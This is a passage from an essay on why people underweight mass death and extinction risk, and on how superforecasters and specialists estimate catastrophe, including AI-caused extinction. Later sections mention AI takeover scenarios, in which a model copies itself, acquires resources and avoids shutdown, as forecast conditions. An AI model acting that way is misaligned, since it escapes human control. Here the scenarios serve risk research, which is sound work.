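Slovic wanted to explain why governments and the public so often do little about mass murder. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. During the first weeks, the United Nations cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270, although the force's commander believed that 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of lives. In 2004, the nightly news on the three main American television networks gave a total of 26 minutes to the killings in Darfur, Sudan.

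Slovic argued that numbing couldn't fully explain why mass deaths move people less than a single death. On the numbing curve, the first deaths cause strong feeling and further deaths add to it, so someone moved by one murder in Darfur should be at least as moved by 100,000. He therefore proposed another curve, on which feeling is strongest for a single victim, begins to fall with the second and eventually collapses.

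But genocide is a poor test of either curve. Slovic acknowledges that governments also face political obstacles and physical risks when they intervene, and viewers who heard almost nothing about Darfur can't have been numbed by the death toll. People also sometimes respond generously to mass death. Private donors gave more than $1 billion after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Västfjäll and colleagues reply that such disasters come with vivid coverage and stories about individual victims. They may be right, but if so, coverage explains the neglect of Darfur better than the number of victims does.

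### Rokia and the statistics

Charities often advertise with one named child because they expect donors to give more to an identified victim than to a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested this identified-victim effect in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 159 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One group saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and gave an average of $2.38. Another read about millions of hungry people in several African countries and gave $1.14. A third read about both and gave $1.43.

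So the statistics seemed to reduce sympathy for Rokia instead of increasing concern for everyone else. In another experiment, a short lesson about the identified-victim effect also reduced giving to Rokia, which made people's gifts more consistent across the two appeals. Gifts to Rokia averaged $2.83 without the lesson and $1.36 with it, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly differed ($1.17 and $1.26).

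Rokia's appeal described fewer victims than the statistical one, but it also included a name, a face and a story, so the experiment can't show how much the number of victims mattered.

The original research may not show anything more general, because Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated it and found no sign of the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists their attempt as a failed replication. In the first of the original experiments, whether the victim was identified accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. In the replication it accounted for 0%, with a confidence interval that had an upper limit of 0.3%. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed earlier studies, which together had shown a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help given. After they allowed for journals' preference for positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

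UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed in field experiments. Charities that still rely on the effect may not get the results they expect.

### Does compassion collapse at two?

To test whether the number of victims matters, researchers have to give every victim a name and a face. Västfjäll and colleagues told some Swedish students about Rokia, others about a boy called Moussa, and others about both children.

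| Experiment | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined gifts, 208 students | 37.7 kronor | 26.3 kronor | Not tested |
| Real gifts, 168 students | 24.5 kronor | 21.5 kronor | Not tested |
| Real gifts, 107 students who saw groups of every size | 24.9 kronor | 23.4 kronor | 21.3 kronor |
| Imagined gifts, 131 students | 31.8 kronor | 25.9 kronor | 20.0 kronor |

Donations fell each time, but the declines were much smaller when students gave real money. The second experiment's result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which makes it easier to confirm a difference in the expected direction. The third is more convincing because the researchers could compare each student's gifts to groups of different sizes. They also measured a cheek muscle used in smiling, which was most active when students looked at one child. Students seem to have given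 less to larger groups because they felt less pleasure at the thought of helping, not because they felt more distress.

In the fourth experiment, calling the children a family and showing them in one photograph removed the decline. Students offered 32.1 kronor to a family of eight, about as much as to a single child. If this is right, people can care about eight victims as much as one when they think of them as a single unit. People might be able to think of humanity this way too, but the experiments didn't test that.

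An earlier, more famous experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov also found that people gave more to one sick child than to a group of eight. But in a version where people could choose between one of the children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. When they could compare the two, they evidently understood that more lives were at stake.

Kogut and Ritov's result has also failed to replicate. When other researchers asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give towards a $500,000 treatment, people offered about $3 whether it would save one child or eight. The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, since many people offered the full amount. But treating the eight children would save eight times as many lives for the same price, so the equal offers still suggest that people give little weight to the number of lives.

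*Helping one or helping many* (2019), a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, supports compassion fade. It combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people were less willing to help larger groups and gave them less help. They expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would make less of a difference, but their concern for the victims did not fall significantly. On this evidence, "compassion collapse" is a misleading name, because people may care just as much about a large group but doubt that they can do much for it.

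However, combining studies doesn't correct for experiments that researchers never published. According to the review that UK Fundraising describes, meta-analyses of published studies probably overstate effects. When Maier and colleagues corrected for these missing experiments, the identified-victim effect almost disappeared.

Donors outside the laboratory don't seem to give less to larger groups, at least when they can see several appeals at once. In *Compassion for all*, Meier found that campaigns for larger groups raised more money on GoFundMe, a website where people browse many campaigns side by side. In the published version of the analysis, the effect weakened as groups grew. Numbing predicts this pattern, whereas a collapse of compassion would have made donations fall once there was a second victim.

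The evidence that people respond weakly to the number of victims is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they respond less to many victims than to one. The second claim would better explain why people neglect extinction, but it relies heavily on small studies, and larger ones have given it little support.

### Avoiding the feeling

The usual explanation for numbing and collapse is that people have a limited capacity for emotion. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) proposed instead that people expect mass suffering to be overwhelming or expensive, so they suppress their feelings about it.

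In one experiment, 120 students saw pictures of either one child from Darfur or eight. Some students knew they would later have to say how much they would donate, and they reported slightly more compassion for one child than for eight, although the difference could easily have been chance. The other students expected only to rate their feelings, and they reported more compassion for the eight. If emotions couldn't respond to groups, removing the prospect of a donation shouldn't have made a difference.

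In a second experiment, 60 students continuously rated how upset they were while looking at one, four or eight children. Students who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset by larger groups, but the others showed no clear difference. In a third experiment, students felt less for larger groups when told to dampen their emotions, but not when told to let themselves feel them.

These results fit together well, but the samples were small. Västfjäll and colleagues also found that changes in donations followed changes in positive feelings, which is hard to explain if people are suppressing distress. Reduced positive feelings and suppressed distress could each explain the effect for different people or different appeals.

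Cameron and Payne's explanation suggests how weak feelings might also affect probability estimates. A man who finds the thought of nuclear war unbearable may switch off a documentary about it and never hear how close some past crises came to war. His estimate of the risk could then stay too low. But he would also miss reassuring evidence, such as how many safeguards a launch order has to pass. The experiments can't show which omission would matter more, because the researchers gave participants the facts about the victims and didn't ask them to estimate a risk.

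### The death tolls people are used to

In 2009, Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed a quite different theory, which doesn't require any limit on emotion. They suggested that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. Most fatal events kill a few people, and very few kill thousands, so a death toll doesn't have to be very large to exceed nearly all the ones people remember.

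Suppose a woman judges how bad an event is by comparing its death toll with those of ten events she remembers from the news, which killed 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12, 40, 300 and 20,000 people. An accident that kills 10 people is deadlier than six of them, and one that kills 100 is deadlier than eight. An earthquake that kills 1,000 is deadlier than nine, and a war that kills a million is deadlier than all ten. The increase from 10 deaths to 100 therefore affects her judgment more than the increase from 1,000 to a million. Human extinction is also deadlier than all ten, so by this measure it is no worse than the war.

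Olivola and Sagara tested the theory on choices like the one about the chemical train, in which numbing makes people more willing to gamble with lives. They found that changing the death tolls people saw beforehand changed how willing they were to gamble. People were also less willing to gamble in countries where they more often hear of events with many deaths.

If they are right, numbing depends on which death tolls someone has heard about. Historians of the Black Death and specialists in existential risk have more large death tolls to compare with a new one than readers of local news do. The specialists may therefore feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion more strongly than outsiders, even if both groups agree on how likely each disaster is.

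### Is extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

Extinction would also prevent any future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors of the first could recover and humanity could still have a long future.

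Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to members of the public in the UK and the US and to students at Oxford, in research with 2,507 participants. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. They then asked everyone who had ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third thought extinction "uniquely bad", meaning much worse than coming close to it.

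Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

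| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people in the original version therefore gave the answer Parfit expected. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Twenty-eight of them answered the original version, which included no reminder about the future, and 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad.

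The public's answers can be explained without numbing. With a world population of 8 billion, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who considers only the number of deaths, and counts each one equally, should find the first difference four times as large. Numbing would raise that ratio, to about 8.5 if a is 0.5, but it wouldn't change which difference is larger.

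### A bias or a moral view?

Schubert and colleagues think that the public's answers partly reflect a failure to consider the future. A few sentences reminding people to consider it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Few people would call a judgement well considered if a reminder of something obvious could change it. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

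But about half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still disagreed after the reminder. They can't all have forgotten about the future, since they had just read about it. The reminder may also have changed people's factual beliefs. Participants who got it read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population, which someone in the original group might reasonably have doubted. If she thought the survivors would struggle for a few decades and then die out, the first catastrophe would already destroy most of the future, and the second would be hardly worse.

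The answers about a very good future are even less useful as evidence of bias, because that version changed how much would be lost in extinction. People can consistently think that losing a paradise is worse than losing a world like today's. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future also thought extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

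It is also not clearly a mistake to care mainly about the people who would die. Many philosophers think improving an existing person's life matters more than creating another happy person, and some think creating one isn't a benefit at all. In the same survey, respondents rated whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). People without a firm view on this have no strong reason to count the unborn generations as a loss.

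The zebra answers fit this moral view too. People may value the survival of both species, but care so much more about individual humans that the deaths outweigh everything else. The sterilisation answers are harder to explain this way, because nobody dies in either catastrophe. Most participants still thought that 80% of people becoming sterile was a bigger change than the remaining 20% also becoming sterile, which would end humanity. Some may have been thinking of the billions who would want children and couldn't have them, but others may have just chosen the larger percentage.

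Researchers could separate a bias from a considered view by giving the same people the strongest arguments on both sides and asking them again a month later. Those who had only overlooked the future should change their answers and keep the new ones, while those with a settled moral view shouldn't change their answers much.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that society may spend so little on preventing extinction partly because the public thinks a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity would be nearly as bad. This can't be the main reason, because people who think so should still want to spend heavily on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, even if they give no weight to future generations.

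## Do generalist forecasters underestimate unprecedented events?

In surveys that ask for percentages, the public's estimates of extinction risk are about as high as the specialists'. Superforecasters are the outsiders who give much lower estimates, and they are unusually good with numbers and seem to remember that small risks add up. If a bias lowers their estimates, it most likely comes from their habit of expecting the future to look mostly like the past, which is also what made them accurate.

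### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists took part. They estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged teams of superforecasters with teams of specialists. Finally, each team saw what other teams had predicted.

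Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but a bonus due in 2100 is unlikely to motivate forecasters in 2022. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. People who have to predict a well-informed group's answers without seeing them should do well by working out where the evidence points. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, members of the public who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The experiment used short-run questions, so it can't show whether the method works for questions about 2100.

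The tournament used reciprocal scoring for the distant dates and paid cash bonuses for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. It also awarded prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. The table shows the final medians. In the AI rows, "specialists" means only the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
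| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

The last row shows that the two groups agreed about natural causes, for which millions of years of evidence provide a base rate. They disagreed about dangers that people have only recently created. The specialists were therefore not more worried about everything, which Karger had thought possible. Both groups also gave very small percentages in the last row, so the superforecasters' 1% probably isn't just the lowest number that came to mind.

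Four months of argument did little to narrow the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters. At the start, the specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%, a ratio of 12. By the end the ratio was still about 8. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so some of the change may reflect who stayed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that both sides were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will arrive soon enough to prove either side wrong.

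The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates themselves. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of specialists (only five people). This supports the low estimates if predicting other forecasters is a sign of good judgement. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in its summary of the AI results that this may explain their higher scores.

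### Starting from the base rate

Superforecasters got their name in a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, and it won the competition. Each year it put the most accurate 2% in teams together and called them superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions concerned events with probabilities between 10% and 90%. The superforecasters' record is therefore weak evidence of how well they can judge a chance of 1%, let alone one of 0.01%.

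A typical superforecaster starts with the base rate and adjusts it for whatever is different this time. If she is asked whether a president will lose office this year, she might find that 5% of comparable presidents lose office in a given year, then raise her estimate to 8% because the army seems restless.

This usually works because most dramatic things that could happen in a given year don't. Suppose a tournament asks about the chance of a coup in each of 100 countries, and five have one. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who says 5% for every country averages 0.0475. A more nervous forecaster who says 20% averages 0.07. Someone who says 0% averages 0.05, which beats the nervous forecaster despite missing all five coups.

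A forecaster can therefore score well and still fail to foresee any of the events that matter most. Long-range forecasts give some evidence of whether real forecasters do this. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Some questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and others asked which borders would change. Over 25 years, a change occurred in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

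Over 10 and 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation made much better forecasts than a rule that always predicted no change. Generalists mostly beat the rule too, but by less. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists exaggerated the danger less than generalists did, even though they had a professional reason to exaggerate it. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and both groups' estimates were too low on average.

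The study included only 15 proliferation specialists, and its generalists were educated people from other fields, not superforecasters. Still, it is one of the few tests over such a long period. Its results don't support a simple rule about whom to trust, because generalists overestimated one kind of rare change and underestimated another.

Nuclear war was the closest thing in the study to an unprecedented catastrophe. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, where a higher score is worse. The ranking therefore depends on whether a war happened, and we have only one history to score the forecasters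 on.

The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, nearly 40 times what the historical base rate would suggest. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. An estimate based only on that record, ignoring everything that has changed since 1945, would put the chance of extinction in the 78 years to 2100 at about 0.03%. The superforecasters may have adjusted too little for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, but they clearly didn't rule out extinction just because it has never happened.

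### Fast AI and expensive hydrogen

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results, and the biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models: competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts. The fourth covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

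| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. Each of the four results alone favours the specialists by a factor of between two and four. But all four have the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, and anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to get all four wrong. We therefore can't multiply the factors as if the results were independent, which would give about 65 and be strong evidence. Together, the four results are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

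Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The specialists' median forecast was that the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

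The superforecasters don't always underestimate change. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better forecasts about AI may reflect real knowledge of the field. They may also reflect a general expectation that technology will move fast, which improves forecasts only in fields where it does move fast.

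Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The tournament's public sample was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, so skill did matter on these questions. Yet individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Combining everyone's forecasts into a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

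The "no change" rule did well because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Its record doesn't show that it is a good guide to catastrophe. In Europe, the rule would also have done well every year from 1900 to 1913, but it would have missed the outbreak of the First World War in 1914.

The institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run estimates to trust more. But it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and participants' estimates of extinction or other long-run risks.

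More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

### From technical progress to catastrophe

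For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a sufficiently advanced system, the system has to act against human interests or serve someone who does, people have to give it power or fail to stop it taking some, and the harm has to reach everyone. The superforecasters who gave low estimates argued mostly about the later steps. They said that millions of people live in remote places, that humans would fight back, and that governments would be reluctant to let AI control critical systems. These arguments could be right even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

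A survey after the tournament makes it possible to estimate how much their slowness about AI matters. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI (defined here as AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070.

| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 2% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |

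(The first column differs from the tournament's medians because only some participants answered the survey.) The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If the AI results since then have convinced one of them that AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, she should raise her estimate of extinction from 0.225% to about 1% to be consistent. This is the best evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the risk, because it uses their own view of how dangerous AGI would be. But the specialists should also raise their estimate, to 6%, so the gap between the groups shrinks by only about a sixth on the log-odds scale.

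She might reasonably give a probability above 1%. AGI in 2030 would leave 40 more years for something to go wrong than AGI in 2070, and the survey had no question about such an early date. A forecaster who has been badly wrong about how fast AI would develop might also become less sure of her reasons for thinking it would be safe.

In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments well, but hardly anyone changed their estimate.

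The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. When asked about AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, including those that halve the population and leave the survivors much worse off, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group gave 40%. People who give an AI disaster a 30% chance don't find it unthinkable. They disagree with the worried group largely about when it might happen, and normalcy bias doesn't obviously explain why someone would expect disaster in 2500 but not in 2080.

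The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%. That forecast is easier to doubt than the rest of their reasoning, because the tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated AI's test results.

On nearer dangers, the two kinds of forecaster tend to agree more. In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030, but tests run during the study suggested that a model had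 already done it. The specialists also underestimated how far the technology had come, so the mistake isn't limited to generalists.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has repeatedly surveyed several hundred specialists since 2025, has had similar results. Superforecasters and specialists mostly made similar forecasts about AI over the next few years, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected slower progress. The panel tests views about technology better than the tournament did because it concentrates on one subject and repeats its surveys. But most of its questions are about what AI will do and how widely people will use it, so it provides little evidence about extinction.

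Not all good generalist forecasters give estimates near 1%. Samotsvety (2024), a group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, published its members' probabilities for events that might lead to an existential catastrophe. The six estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%, with an aggregate of 9.7%. In 2022 the group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. However, these events differ from those in the tournament, and people who join a group that discusses AI risk may be more worried to begin with.

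### Recessions and Covid-19

Economists have a reputation for missing disasters, and recessions happen often enough to test it. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Those countries had 153 recessions in that time. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the consensus of private-sector economists in April of the preceding year predicted only five of them. Forecasters at the International Monetary Fund did no better.

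Forecasters could miss these recessions without underestimating the risk. The sample has 153 recessions in 63 countries over 23 years, or about one per country every nine or ten years. An economist with no special information should therefore put the chance of a recession next year at about 11%. If someone asks her for a single growth figure, she will give a positive one because a recession is unlikely. She could do this every year and miss every recession, even though her probability was right throughout.

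Forecasters' errors during recession years are harder to excuse. When such a year began, they usually knew it would be worse than normal, but they didn't grasp how much worse until it was almost over. They cut their forecasts faster than in ordinary years, but not fast enough. An and colleagues also found that economists missed strong booms. Optimism would explain the missed recessions but not the missed booms, so a general reluctance to absorb news, good or bad, is a better explanation.

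In a similar case, superforecasters on 20 February 2020 gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed Covid-19 cases a month later, as the blogger Scott Alexander recorded in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020). The World Health Organization's count on 20 March was over 230,000.

The forecast wasn't absurd, because the count stood at about 76,000, nearly all of it in China, where the outbreak was slowing down. But about 1,000 people outside China had already tested positive. If that number doubled every four days, it would reach roughly 150,000 by 20 March, and adding China's 80,000 would give almost exactly the real figure. A forecaster who assumed that the present would continue had to choose between a constant number of cases and a constant growth rate, which gave very different forecasts.

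Specialists made the same kind of mistake. In mid-March, American infectious disease modellers expected far fewer confirmed US cases by the end of the month than the actual total of more than 120,000. The total was especially hard to predict because testing was growing, and a country that tests more people finds more cases.

These failures support a limited version of the counter-bias argument. Forecasters of all kinds can be slow to recognise that a rare event has begun, much as people are in a fire, but they correct themselves within weeks or months as evidence arrives. An estimate of extinction by 2100 differs because the event hasn't begun and there is no daily count to correct the estimate against. If forecasters are too slow here as well, we should see them fail to react to warning signs, such as recent progress in AI. We could check this by asking the tournament's superforecasters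 the same questions again and seeing whether their estimates have risen as much as their own conditional forecasts implied.

### How many forecasts would it take to tell 1% from 0.1%?

The obvious way to test whether superforecasters underestimate small risks is to collect their forecasts of unlikely events and count how many happen, but this requires a large number of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives each rare event in a series a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The table shows the probability that none of the events happens, depending on which forecaster is right.

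| Number of questions | No events if the true chance is 1% | No events if the true chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 68% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 630 | 0.2% | 53% |

The first row matches the 38 tournament questions that have resolved. Even if all of them had been about rare events and none of those events had happened, the result would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.4 (96% divided by 68%). Many of the questions were about prices and test scores, so the tournament provides even weaker evidence.

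We would need about 630 questions to keep the risk of siding with the wrong forecaster at 5% or less, whichever one is right. We would expect about six events if the true chance were 1%, and probably none or one if it were 0.1%. We could then side with the forecaster who said 1% if at least three events happened, and otherwise with the one who said 0.1%. A tournament that resolved 20 such questions a year would need more than 30 years.

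The questions also have to be independent. Six hundred questions about nuclear war, one for each pair of cities, would be nearly useless, because a single crisis could determine the answers to most of them. Even with independent questions, the test would only distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war is 0.074%, and checking estimates that small would take thousands of questions.

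Ordinary scores make this worse. If one forecaster gives a rare event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the specialists' 8.6% beats the superforecasters' 2.3% by about 0.12, as much as the combined difference from 1,200 such rare events. Someone could have an excellent overall score and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every small risk. Even when the rare event does happen, the two forecasters' scores are close, at 0.98 for the 1% forecast and 0.998 for the 0.1% forecast.

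For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If the event occurs, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for one of 0.1%. This gives forecasters a strong reason not to treat a disaster as impossible, but it doesn't reduce the number of events needed to find out who is right.

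Betting markets provide thousands of unlikely events with known results, and they suggest that people overestimate small chances. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers studied more than six million entries in American horse races for *Explaining the Favorite–Longshot Bias* (2010). Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked on average, compared with about 5.5% for bets on favourites. At exactly 100 to 1, a loss of 61% means that the horse wins about once in 260 races. Even after allowing for the racetrack's cut, that is only about half as often as the odds imply.

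But gamblers aren't superforecasters, and some may knowingly overpay for the excitement of a possible big win. Prediction markets, where people trade on political and other events, can overstate small chances for another reason, which is that traders earn too little by correcting them. Suppose the market gives some disaster a 3% chance within five years, and a trader is sure the real chance is close to zero. To profit, she has to tie up 97 cents for five years to gain three. She'd earn more from a savings account, so she doesn't trade, and the market continues to show 3%.

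Karger's team is testing different ways of asking about small probabilities that researchers already know, such as the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone. It can then use the format that gives the most accurate answers for questions about extinction. Early results suggested that some formats work better than others. The method could show whether superforecasters tend to write 1% when they ought to write 0.1%, or the reverse, but not whether they understand the dangers of AI or engineered diseases. A person can be perfectly calibrated about lightning and still miss the main reason that a new technology is dangerous.

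## Do these biases cancel the self-selection of specialists?

Superforecasters tend to expect the world to stay much as it is, which may make their estimates of catastrophe too low. Specialists may have entered their field because they were already worried, which would make their estimates too high. It is tempting to conclude that the two errors cancel and that the truth lies about halfway between. This offset argument has three premises:

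1. Self-selection makes the specialists' estimates too high.
2. Biases make the outsiders' estimates too low.
3. The two errors are about the same size.

If only the specialists or only the outsiders err, the other group's estimate is right. If both err but one errs much more, the truth is close to the estimate of the group that errs less.

### How strong is the self-selection?

The specialists in the 2022 tournament were not a random sample of scientists. The organisers approached organisations that work on existential risk as well as universities and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the tournament report's finding that 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways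 to do good, and many of its members treat existential risk as a top priority. Specialists don't need these meetups to learn their own subjects, so the figure suggests that many of them shared more than professional knowledge. But it doesn't show whether the movement shaped their views on risk, because some may have attended as a result of what they had learned in their work.

Self-selection can also work the other way. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the most worried specialists may have stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. At a summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction by 2100, compared with 6% for the tournament's specialists. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong,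 so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than most. If both things happened, the gap between specialists and superforecasters would have been even wider had everyone taken part.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy gives self-selection as one of his reasons for preferring the superforecasters' estimates to the specialists'. He noticed that participants who worried more about AI also gave higher estimates for a catastrophe that seemed to have little to do with AI, as if they were pessimistic in general. He thinks it plausible that people who are too pessimistic are especially likely to study catastrophes. But the specialists' estimates for natural causes were no higher than the superforecasters', so any self-selection seems to favour people who worry about new technology in particular.

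Self-selection is easier to see when people are only choosing how to spend an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median answer in the 40–60% range for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The midpoint of the audience's range, 50%, is 19 times higher in odds.

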